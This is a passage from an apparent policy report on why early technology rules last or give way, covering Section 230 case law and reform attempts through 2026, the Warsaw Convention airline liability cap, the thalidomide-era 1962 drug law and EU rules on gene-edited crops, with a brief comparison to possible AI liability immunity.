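The first was about the word "publisher". In defamation law, everyone who passes on a statement publishes it, so Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor is a type of publisher held to a more lenient standard. Once somebody complains about a post, the service has to decide whether to keep or remove it, and he considered that decision a publisher's job.

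Wilkinson's other reason was practical. If a complaint were enough to create liability, anyone who disliked a post could send one. The service would then have to investigate quickly or delete the post, and with millions of users it would usually delete. It would also have a reason not to look for harmful posts itself, because knowing about a post could make it liable.

A service could therefore leave up a post it knew was defamatory and still be immune. Under *Cubby*, CompuServe would have lost its defence as soon as it knew.

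Rozenshtein thinks Wilkinson read too much into the statute, because *Stratton Oakmont*, the decision Congress was reacting to, treated publishers and distributors as separate categories. The same Congress had also voted to punish people who knowingly displayed indecent material to children, so it can hardly have wanted as little government interference as possible. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* makes a similar criticism, that Wilkinson found a broad free-speech purpose in a law meant to encourage screening. However, Cox and Wyden, the law's sponsors, have since said that Wilkinson was right. Rozenshtein replies, correctly, that two sponsors cannot speak for the whole Congress, but their support makes the broad reading harder to dismiss as a judge's invention.

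English law shows that another rule was possible. Parliament's Defamation Act 1996 protected an online service only if it took reasonable care and had no reason to believe it was contributing to a defamatory statement. In *Godfrey v Demon*, an internet provider left a posting up after the person it defamed complained in January 1997, and the judge ruled that the provider could not use that defence. Congress passed Section 230 in the same year as the English Act, but within a few years American courts had ruled that it protected a service that ignored a complaint.

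### How one court's reading became the national rule

*Zeran* bound federal courts in only five states, from Maryland to South Carolina. Courts elsewhere were free to disagree, particularly as the Supreme Court declined to hear Zeran's appeal, but few did. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), written by lawyers who advise Congress, lists nine other federal appeals courts that largely adopted Wilkinson's reasoning, from the Tenth Circuit in 2000 to the Second Circuit in 2015. The Eleventh Circuit noted the agreement but decided its case on other grounds. The Seventh Circuit rejected part of the reasoning in 2008, though it still dismissed the claim.

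State courts mostly ruled the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Test of Time* (2016) cites *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, in which California's highest court refused in 2006 to restore distributor liability, which a lower California court had accepted.

Trial judges soon applied the immunity in cases where the facts favored the company less. According to the Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest*, AOL had paid the gossip writer Matt Drudge and promoted his column in *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998). The court still ruled that AOL was not liable for what Drudge wrote. The judge added that he would have agreed with the plaintiffs if existing law had not bound him.

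The nine later appeals rulings are weaker evidence for the broad reading than they look, because the judges did not reach them independently. Each court had the earlier decisions to consider, and companies had already begun to rely on them. Hathaway described this dependence on the order of cases. In 2003 Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit suggested a much narrower reading, in which (c)(1) is only a definition and (c)(2) grants the actual immunity. If that opinion had come six years earlier, other courts might have started from it. They might also have rejected it, since Wilkinson's reading fits the words of (c)(1) reasonably well. *Zeran* clearly made a disputed reading the starting point for every later case.

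### Winning early

Companies usually invoke Section 230 before trial. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the defendant runs an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else provided the information. If all three answers are yes, the judge can dismiss the case before the two sides exchange documents or question witnesses.

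Getting a case dismissed early saves a lot of money. The Cato Institute cites estimates from Engine, an organisation that represents start-ups, that a motion to dismiss usually costs between $15,000 and $40,000, while a full case can cost hundreds of thousands. Engine has an interest in the answer, but few litigators would dispute that the gap is large. The Congressional Research Service cites a study by David Ardia of federal decisions up to September 2009, which found that almost all came either on a motion to dismiss or at summary judgment, a later stage that still avoids a trial. Some of the victories at summary judgment would still have been expensive, because that stage often follows months of gathering evidence.

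Goldman thinks this procedural advantage accounts for much of the statute's value. Without it, a website that would eventually win under the First Amendment would have to pay for a longer lawsuit. More than 1,700 cases have cited Section 230, but its main effect is to prevent lawsuits from being filed. According to Goldman, it has almost eliminated suits over individual decisions to remove or keep a post.

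Courts also never worked out what platforms owe to the people they harm, as Carson complained, because they dismissed cases early. Rozenshtein calls this backlog of unanswered questions "interpretive debt", and it makes the rule harder to replace. If Congress repealed Section 230, courts would have to resolve in a few years questions they would otherwise have resolved over three decades, and platforms would probably delete a lot of lawful speech while they waited. Even someone who thinks *Zeran* was a mistake could reasonably hesitate to reverse it now.

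### Companies that grew up under the rule

Google started in 1998, Facebook in 2004 and YouTube in 2005, so none of them had operated without Section 230. By 2024, platforms under its protection received 65% of US spending on digital advertising, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures cited by the Milken Institute. In a clear example of policy feedback, a clause that a few early online services had wanted now had the support of some of the world's richest companies.

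Those companies did defend it. When senators proposed an exception for sex trafficking in 2017, the Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, opposed the bill for months before accepting an amended version. Defenders also argue that small companies need the immunity more than large ones. The Cato Institute cites a comparison by Mike Masnick, founder of the website Techdirt, in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, against just under 8% of digital music start-ups, which had weaker legal protection. This is weak evidence because music start-ups also need licences from a few powerful record companies.

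By 2026, according to Goldman, no politically powerful group still openly supported Section 230. Goldman expects that a repeal bill would pass either chamber of Congress overwhelmingly if its leaders allowed a vote. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had already told Congress in 2021 that platforms should have to earn the immunity by showing that they have systems for removing unlawful content, which Facebook could afford more easily than its smaller competitors.

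Rozenshtein argues that the large platforms are quite happy with *Zeran* and that this makes Congress less likely to act. Both accounts can be true, because a company that benefits from inaction doesn't need to campaign for the law in public. But if Goldman is right about the votes, lobbying alone can't explain why the law survives. Goldman's prediction is untested, though. A vote for repeal would have consequences for a senator that denouncing Section 230 does not, and Cruz had stopped calling for full repeal by the hearing in March 2026.

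### The trade agreement

The United States also wrote the rule into a trade agreement, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), which took effect in July 2020. Article 19.17 requires each country not to treat an online service as the creator of other people's content when deciding who is liable for harm, and to protect services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In 2019, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, tried to have the article removed because it might discourage Congress from changing Section 230, but failed.

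The article binds the three governments towards each other, but it does not stop Congress from passing a law that conflicts with it. Under the statute that put the agreement into effect, US law prevails where the two conflict, and a private company cannot sue to enforce the agreement. If Congress repealed Section 230, Canada or Mexico could bring a trade dispute and, if they won, withdraw trade benefits of similar value. The agreement also has exceptions for criminal law and intellectual property, and lets countries comply through court decisions instead of a statute. The article therefore gives opponents of reform an argument and adds a possible cost to repeal, but it is a much weaker obstacle than the Senate filibuster.

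The agreement is also easier to reopen than Section 230, which has no expiry date. It lasts for 16 years unless the three countries extend it, and they had to review it in 2026. On 1 July the United States declined to extend it, which started annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*). CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026) reported that the agreement would remain in effect until 2036. That was still the position in November, according to Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*. Article 19.17 therefore still applies, but it will expire in 2036 unless all three governments extend the agreement.

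### Many bills and one real cut

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of bills that would repeal Section 230, attach conditions to its immunity, or exclude particular harms from it. *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (Holmes, 2023) describes bills that would limit the immunity when software recommends a post. A draft from Senator Warner's office would remove protection for paid speech and require the service to prove that it qualifies for immunity. Putting the burden of proof on the service could make early dismissal much harder to obtain, because a judge might need evidence before ruling.

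By the start of 2024, Congress had amended the section only twice. The 1998 amendment required services to tell new customers that parental controls were available, and left the immunity alone. The first real cut came in 2018, 22 years after enactment, with a law known as FOSTA. (In 2025 Congress passed a separate law requiring platforms to remove intimate images that people post without consent.)

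The large number of failed bills is poor evidence of lock-in by itself. Only around 2% of all bills in a typical recent Congress become law, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the Section 230 bills were meant to make platforms remove more material, while others were meant to make them remove less. Going 22 years without an amendment is not extraordinary either, since about one law in three would last that long if each had a 5% chance of being amended each year.

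FOSTA passed because of Backpage, a classifieds site that carried advertisements for sex, including sex with trafficked children. Courts had ruled that Section 230 protected the site from victims' lawsuits. FOSTA lets victims sue when a website's conduct amounts to sex trafficking under federal law. It also lets states prosecute conduct that would break the federal trafficking law or amount to the new federal offence of running a website with intent to promote prostitution. The House passed it by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

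Such large majorities show that Congress can cut back the immunity when the harm is narrow and nobody wants to defend it. In Krehbiel's terms, even the most reluctant senators preferred the bill to existing law. But FOSTA left *Zeran*'s general rule intact, and it probably wasn't needed against its main target, Backpage. Federal agents seized the site five days before President Trump signed the bill, using criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked.

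The Cato Institute says that prosecutors have rarely used FOSTA, that nobody has won a civil case against a platform under it, and that websites have removed sex education and safety information for sex workers to avoid risk. Cato opposes cuts to Section 230 immunity, but government auditors also found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the offence FOSTA created only once. Opponents of further reform now cite FOSTA, the first successful amendment to Section 230, as a warning, which may make the law harder to amend again.

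### *Gonzalez v. Google*

In 2023 the Supreme Court had its best opportunity to settle the scope of Section 230. The case arose from the death of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google, arguing that YouTube had helped the group recruit by recommending its videos to users. Lower courts held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, because recommending a video is part of publishing it. The family replied that YouTube's recommendations were its own conduct, separate from the videos.

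Several justices said at the hearing that the arguments confused them. Justice Elena Kagan joked that the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet" and suggested that narrowing the immunity was Congress's job. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also preferred leaving the law as it was and "put the burden on Congress to change that". In the end, the Court didn't interpret Section 230. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it held that similar accusations did not amount to aiding terrorism, so the Gonzalez family's claim would probably fail with or without the immunity.

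Courts often avoid a hard question when an easier one decides the case, so this was not an endorsement of *Zeran*. But it left the broad reading in place in most of the country, although some lower courts have narrowed it since 2021. Rozenshtein thinks leaving the matter to Congress has the wrong effect, because the groups with the most influence over Congress already have the rule they want. A narrow ruling would give the platforms a reason to ask for a new statute, and Congress might then write a clearer one. If Congress stayed deadlocked, though, the platforms and the people suing them could spend years in court without a clear rule.

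## How Section 230 has been narrowed, and what its history shows

While Congress and the Supreme Court left *Zeran*'s broad reading of Section 230 in place, lawyers for injured people looked for claims it did not block. The most successful claims borrowed from product liability, the maker's legal responsibility for harm done by a defective product. By the end of 2026, although the text of Section 230 had barely changed, courts had ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay billions of dollars over how it designed and described its services.

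### Suing over the design

In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat, a messaging app with a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of two of them sued its owner, Snap, arguing that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, reversed the dismissal in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021).

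The Ninth Circuit judges reasoned that Snap could have avoided liability by removing the speed filter, without reviewing or deleting anything its users posted. The parents were therefore suing Snap as the designer of a product. Section 230 did not bar their suit because it only forbids treating Snap as a publisher.

Two years earlier, a similar claim had failed in New York. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend had used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that Grindr should have built in safety features to prevent this, but a federal appeals court held that the harm came from the profiles, which another user had written.

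Many features fall between the speed filter and the fake profiles. Autoplay, which starts a new video when the last one ends, works the same way whatever the videos show, but nobody would watch for hours without the videos. Meta made this argument to a Los Angeles judge, saying that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Goldman objects more generally that a platform's "design choices" are a publisher's decisions about how to gather and present material, so a design claim can bring back the liability that Section 230 rules out. The objection is strong for recommendations, because software picks a post partly for what it contains, but weaker for notifications during school hours, which a company can turn off without looking at any posts.

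The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's software had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, and she died attempting it. Eight weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had written that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be its own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect because it covers only information from someone else. The court suggested that the result might be different if the user had searched for the video.

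Goldman thinks *Anderson* "functionally repealed" Section 230 in the Third Circuit, because every online publisher has First Amendment protection and would lose the immunity for that reason. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the statute's origin. Congress wanted to protect services like Prodigy that chose which posts to keep, but under the Third Circuit's reasoning a service could lose its protection for making that choice.

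Other appeals courts have not followed *Anderson*. A girl who survived the 2015 mass shooting at a church in Charleston sued Meta, arguing that Facebook had radicalized the gunman. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, held that Section 230 barred her claims. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal. The Ninth Circuit also still applies the immunity, even to some product claims. According to Mealey's *High Court Distributes Petition For Conference In CDA Violations Suit Against X* (2026), the court found X, formerly Twitter, immune from several claims that it had let child sexual abuse material stay on the site.

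### The verdicts of 2026

In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in the first large social media trials of this kind. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta under a 1970 consumer protection law. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. This phase of the case ended in a $375 million judgment. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reported that on 6 August the judge added $567 million, for a total of $942 million. The judge also ordered Meta to make its platforms less addictive, verify ages better and limit how its chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal.

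The 1970 law's general terms still applied to a company founded 34 years later, but its penalties had lost most of their value. The Associated Press noted that the $375 million penalty would have been about $3 billion if adjusted for inflation.

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

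Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025, so the New Mexico total is less than six days' profit. The pending lawsuits were a greater danger to the company. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 2,400 addiction lawsuits in the federal courts' combined proceedings, while *Meta, TikTok, Google Must Face 3,000+ Addiction Lawsuits* (Katz, 2026) puts the number above 3,000. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much as Kaley, the companies would owe $18 billion, though many plaintiffs would probably lose or settle for less.

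Meta had tried to stop the federal cases before trial. In the United States a company can usually appeal only after a case ends, but courts allow earlier appeals over some immunities from suit, because winning afterwards does little for a company that should never have faced a trial. In *California v. Meta*, on 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 does not qualify for this exception. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court ruled this way because the section can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit. The judges did not decide whether Section 230 covered the addiction claims.

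This ruling weakens the procedural advantage that Goldman considers a large part of the statute's value. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss a case early, but if one refuses, the company may have to pay for years of evidence-gathering and a trial before it can appeal. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Meta can afford these costs but small services cannot. Cope expects small services to delete more of their users' lawful posts to avoid lawsuits.

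The first federal trial began in Oakland the following week but never reached a verdict. On 26 August state attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Meta also agreed to a "hard cap" on children's daily use, stronger age checks and an end to push notifications during weekday school hours, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The settlement leaves open whether Section 230 would have protected Meta.

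In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico another $25 billion in a separate case. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that a jury had found the company liable for deceiving people about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. Such a claim is about what a company told its users, so it is further from what Section 230 covers than a claim about what users posted.

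### The Buffalo ruling and the Supreme Court

In November 2026 New York's highest court dismissed, by four votes to three, all the design claims in a case against many of the same companies, as Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. A white gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online had killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. Survivors and victims' relatives argued that the companies had helped to radicalise him with platforms built to promote extreme content and compulsive use.

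Only part of that result depended on Section 230. In *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, Goldman (2026) explains that the statute protected Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan because the plaintiffs had never specified what was addictive about those services. Meta, Google and Reddit won on causation, because the majority thought the gunman's decision to commit murder was too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how those companies had designed their platforms.

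The majority limited its conclusion to cases where the addictive features harmed the gunman rather than the people suing. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged a wrongfully addictive design. She had "little doubt" that a young user could connect such a design to their own poor mental health. So four of the seven judges were open to the theory behind the Los Angeles verdict, even though the companies won.

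Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to settle the matter. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) concerns a Nevada case. According to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026), a state court there let the attorney general proceed with claims that Meta designed its services to addict young users. The Nevada Supreme Court (2026) had called the issues nearly identical to those in earlier challenges by TikTok and Snap. In a second petition, described in MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026), Meta asks the justices to overturn a Massachusetts decision that Section 230 does not bar that state's suit. No reports had appeared by early December that the Supreme Court had agreed to hear either case. If it does and sides with Meta, it could undo much of the narrowing of Section 230 since 2021.

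### What Congress has done

Congress has narrowed Section 230 less than the courts have. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid complaint from the person it depicts. Goldman counts it as the second important cut to Section 230, after FOSTA, because it "apparently overrides" the immunity. The duty begins with a complaint, similar to what Kenneth Zeran had wanted for defamation. But the act covers only one kind of post, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, so victims can't sue under it.

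The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), or S. 3546, would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced it on 17 December 2025 with four other Republicans and five Democrats, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026) reported that the committee discussed possible changes to Section 230 at its March hearing. Congress had not repealed the section by December.

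Most of the bill's text deals with other laws. Over thirty years, statutes on trademarks, online drug sales, internet gambling and interstate alcohol shipments have borrowed definitions or exceptions from Section 230, so the bill has to amend each of them. This is a small example of how others come to rely on an early rule, though the drafters needed only a few pages to deal with it.

### Whether it lasted on merit

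Critics think that Congress made an early guess about the internet and never corrected it. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a sponsor of the Sunset bill, argues that the statute was supposed to give small companies room to innovate but now shields companies worth trillions of dollars from people they have harmed. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, answered this criticism in a 2020 statement that Goldman quotes. They denied writing the law for an infant industry. They said they wanted to recognise the "sheer implausibility" of making each website monitor everything its users post, and that the growth in posts since 1996 had only strengthened the case for the law.

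Wyden and Cox argue convincingly that services should not have a duty to check every post in advance. Prodigy could not have read every message in 1995, and no human staff could read everything on YouTube now. But this doesn't explain why a service should keep its immunity after a victim has reported a particular post. In 1998 Congress chose a different rule for copyright, under which a service can lose its protection if it ignores a valid complaint. The European Union has applied a similar principle to unlawful content generally since 2000. YouTube became large under the copyright rule, so immunity as broad as Section 230's was not essential to every large site that hosts other people's material. Complaint systems can be abused, though, and people do use false copyright claims to remove lawful videos, much as Wilkinson predicted in *Zeran*.

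The core of the statute has probably lasted on its merits. Few people want websites to be liable for every user's post from the moment it appears, and the courts that allowed design claims left that protection in place. Merit is a poorer explanation for the immunity websites get when they ignore complaints about posts or recommend posts to users. Congress never clearly discussed that immunity, and other democracies mostly did not copy it.

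### Why Congress has not repealed it

If Goldman is right that a repeal bill would pass either chamber overwhelmingly, Krehbiel's gridlock interval cannot explain why Section 230 survives. An overwhelming majority could end a filibuster and perhaps override a veto. The obstacle would have to come earlier, from whoever decides which bills reach a vote, a power political scientists call agenda control.

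All ten original sponsors of the Sunset bill, for example, sat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, including its chairman, Chuck Grassley. But the bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, no longer supported full repeal. A committee chairman can usually stop a bill by not scheduling a vote on it, and the Senate majority leader can do the same on the floor.

Senators can try to bypass the leadership by asking for unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks the request. In December 2023 Josh Hawley tried this with a bill he had written with Richard Blumenthal, which would have denied companies Section 230 immunity in claims over generative AI. Cruz objected, and the bill went no further.

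House leaders have stopped a popular internet bill before by not bringing it to a vote. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect children, but the full House never voted on it in that Congress. House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, as they did in November 2025 for a bill to release government files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Leaders had resisted that vote for months, and the bill then passed 427 to 1.

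Members have not forced a vote on Section 230, which suggests that support for repeal is broad but not very strong. The sponsors also want repeal for different reasons. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Senator Dick Durbin's office, Klobuchar complains that platforms escape responsibility for child exploitation and fentanyl sales, and Marsha Blackburn that they censor conservatives.

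Suppose 40 senators want platforms to remove more harmful material, 40 want them to remove less lawful speech, and 20 are content with the present law. Eighty senators would call for change, but a bill that pleased only one group of 40 would fail even without a filibuster. All 80 might vote to repeal the law outright, each group hoping that the courts or a later Congress would then choose the rule it preferred. But if platforms responded by deleting millions of lawful posts, the leaders who scheduled the vote would get much of the blame.

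Some sponsors may not want repeal to take effect. Blumenthal described the bill as an ultimatum to technology companies, which could "negotiate sensible reforms now" or lose their immunity. The bill would end the immunity after two years unless Congress acted, whereas now it continues by default, so the companies would have a reason to accept a compromise. The threat works only if they believe that Congress would let the immunity expire, and they might reasonably doubt it because Congress often extends laws that are about to expire.

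Blumenthal also accused Mark Zuckerberg and others of supporting reform in public while their lobbyists fought it in private. This is an opponent's accusation, not evidence of what the lobbyists did. But quiet lobbying is more effective when a few leaders control the agenda, because a company needs to persuade only those leaders not to take up a bill.

Section 230 therefore only partly fits the strict definition of lock-in. Most members of Congress may well prefer another rule, but they don't agree on which one. A vote on a specific replacement would show how much of the delay comes from agenda control and how much from this disagreement.

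### Thirty years, and the comparison with AI

| Change | Date | Full years after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| First cut by Congress (FOSTA) | April 2018 | 22 |
| *Lemmon v. Snap* allows a design claim | May 2021 | 25 |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* | August 2024 | 28 |
| Take It Down Act | May 2025 | 29 |
| First large social media verdicts | March 2026 | 30 |
| Repeal | None by December 2026 | More than 30 |

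Even if Congress had passed the Sunset bill in December 2026, the repeal would not have taken effect until nearly 33 years after Section 230 was enacted. The courts were somewhat faster once they had a workable theory, but almost five years passed between *Lemmon* and the Los Angeles verdict. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that AI can complete would double about 16 times over that period. If AI had a similar immunity, several generations of much more capable systems would probably be released before the courts corrected it.

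The history is less discouraging about whether correction is possible. Carson was right that Section 230 held back courts and states for many years. But state officials and private lawyers eventually found claims outside its scope, including one under a state law older than the internet. Juries accepted those claims, and Meta reached a $17 billion settlement five months after its first large loss.

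Congress has not given AI companies a general immunity like Section 230, and Section 230 itself may not protect a chatbot's answers, because the company's own model composes them. Google and Facebook became rich after Section 230 was in place, whereas leading AI developers already have the money to fight for a favourable rule and defend it from the start. An AI immunity enacted now could therefore have stronger defenders than Section 230 had in its early years, although it would also have more organised opponents.

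The comparison is weakest for the largest harms. Social media lawsuits succeeded partly because thousands of people had suffered similar injuries and could sue one after another, while the companies stayed in business and could pay. Under those conditions, courts can gradually correct a bad rule. They would have far less opportunity if the first serious AI failure were a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

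## Early rules for other technologies that lasted or gave way

Section 230 is famous largely because it lasted, so it is weak evidence of how often early rules last. Governments also set early rules for air travel, medicines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Some of those rules were too lax and some too strict, and governments took from a few months to several decades to change them.

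### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harms it will cause. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understand the real harms, they have built homes, jobs and habits around the technology, and "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (Collingridge, quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

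Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, keeping alternatives available and actively looking for signs of error. This resembles iterative deployment, but Collingridge wanted people to check beforehand that they could still change course.

The dilemma is mainly about technologies, and laws differ because changing them doesn't require physical rebuilding. Replacing the motor car would mean rebuilding cities, but a legislature can repeal a limit on airlines' liability without altering any airports. When a law is very hard to change, the reason is usually political.

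### The cap on airline liability

In the 1920s a single crash could bankrupt an airline. The law firm Benesch traces the 1929 Warsaw Convention to insurers' concern about unlimited damages. Under the treaty, an airline owed at most 125,000 gold francs for a passenger's death or injury on an international flight, which was about $8,300 from 1934 until the early 1970s. In return, passengers no longer had to prove that the airline had been careless. Instead, the airline had to prove that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm. The cap did not apply if the airline committed wilful misconduct.

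By 1955 the cap looked low, and governments agreed to double it. The United States thought the new cap was still far too low, and in November 1965 it gave the required six months' notice that it would leave the treaty. The airlines gave in two days before the notice expired. According to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, they accepted a limit of $75,000, including legal costs, on flights with a stop in the United States. No legislature had to ratify this agreement because it was between the airlines and a US regulator. The treaty let an airline and a passenger agree on a higher limit by contract, so the airlines only had to change their conditions of carriage.

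The agreement kept the United States in the treaty, but inflation reduced the value of the new $75,000 limit. By 1995, that sum bought about as much as $16,000 had in 1966. Governments negotiated a further increase in 1971 that never took effect. In 1983 a related proposal won a 50 to 42 vote in the US Senate but fell short of the two-thirds a treaty needs, partly because some senators thought the higher limit was still too low. Later that year a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing 269 people. Families argued that the airline had lost the cap's protection by printing the notice of it in smaller type than the 1966 agreement required. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1989, so the families had to prove wilful misconduct to recover more than the cap.

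Airlines eventually gave up the cap themselves. Japanese airlines waived it in 1992, and in 1995 members of the International Air Transport Association (IATA) agreed to do the same, after the US government gave them immunity from competition law to discuss it. Holding's *Quick Guide to the Conventions* lists the old limits with a note that airlines had waived them under the IATA agreement. The replacement treaty, *Montreal Convention 1999* (1999), has no overall limit for death or injury, but an airline can escape liability above a certain sum by proving that it was not negligent. The treaty took effect in 2003, 70 years after the Warsaw Convention did.

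This history is partly a warning, because a cap meant to protect an infant industry long outlived the industry's infancy, and formal attempts to amend it kept failing. It is also partly reassuring, because the companies it protected helped to remove it, which policy feedback theory would not predict. By the 1990s large airlines could insure themselves without the cap, and defending it against bereaved families was costly and embarrassing. The threat of withdrawal had also been very effective in 1966, because without an agreement the airlines would have lost the cap in their largest market. The Sunset bill would give opponents of Section 230 a similar threat.

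### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A 1938 US law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. According to the FDA, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not act within 60 days. Both provisions benefited drug companies. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the industry in 1959 and then wrote a bill to change the law.

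Kefauver's bill made little progress, which Capital & Main blames on industry lobbying. EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* reports that Congress had seemed ready to block reform. In June 1962 aides to senior senators met administration officials and industry lawyers without Kefauver and removed much of what he wanted.

Meanwhile, doctors in Europe had discovered that thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects. It harmed at least 10,000 children there. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive the bill, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on its front page on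 15 July. Americans then learned that the manufacturer had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for supposed trials, and that about 20,000 patients, including at least 207 pregnant women, had received them.

The Senate passed a strengthened bill in August by 78 to 0, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective and get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The agency also had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938.

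The political scientist John Kingdon later called such moments "policy windows", when public attention to a problem, a worked-out proposal and a political reason to act coincide. Thalidomide drew public attention and gave Congress a political reason to act, but Kefauver's staff had already spent years on the proposal. Without a bill ready, Congress might have passed something much weaker or taken so long that the public lost interest.

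But a disaster doesn't ensure that lawmakers choose the right remedy. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, and the main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, would not have prevented the birth defects. Kefauver was originally concerned about high prices and had wanted to make companies license their patents to competitors after three years, but Congress left that out. The scandal helped pass the parts of the bill that could plausibly be presented as protecting patients.

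The 1962 law replaced a lax rule within three months of one disaster and has now stood for 64 years, though its critics think it is too strict. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the US market without making them noticeably better. Others replied that the decline had begun before the law and also occurred in other countries. Under pressure from AIDS activists, the FDA created a faster route for drugs against serious illnesses in 1992, but the law still requires drugmakers to prove that their drugs work.

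### Gene-edited crops in Europe

The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) requires companies to get a risk assessment and authorisation before selling a GMO, and then to label and trace it. Legislators exempted organisms made by "mutagenesis", which changes DNA without inserting any from another species. In 2001 this mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, first described in 2012, lets breeders make one chosen change instead of many random ones.

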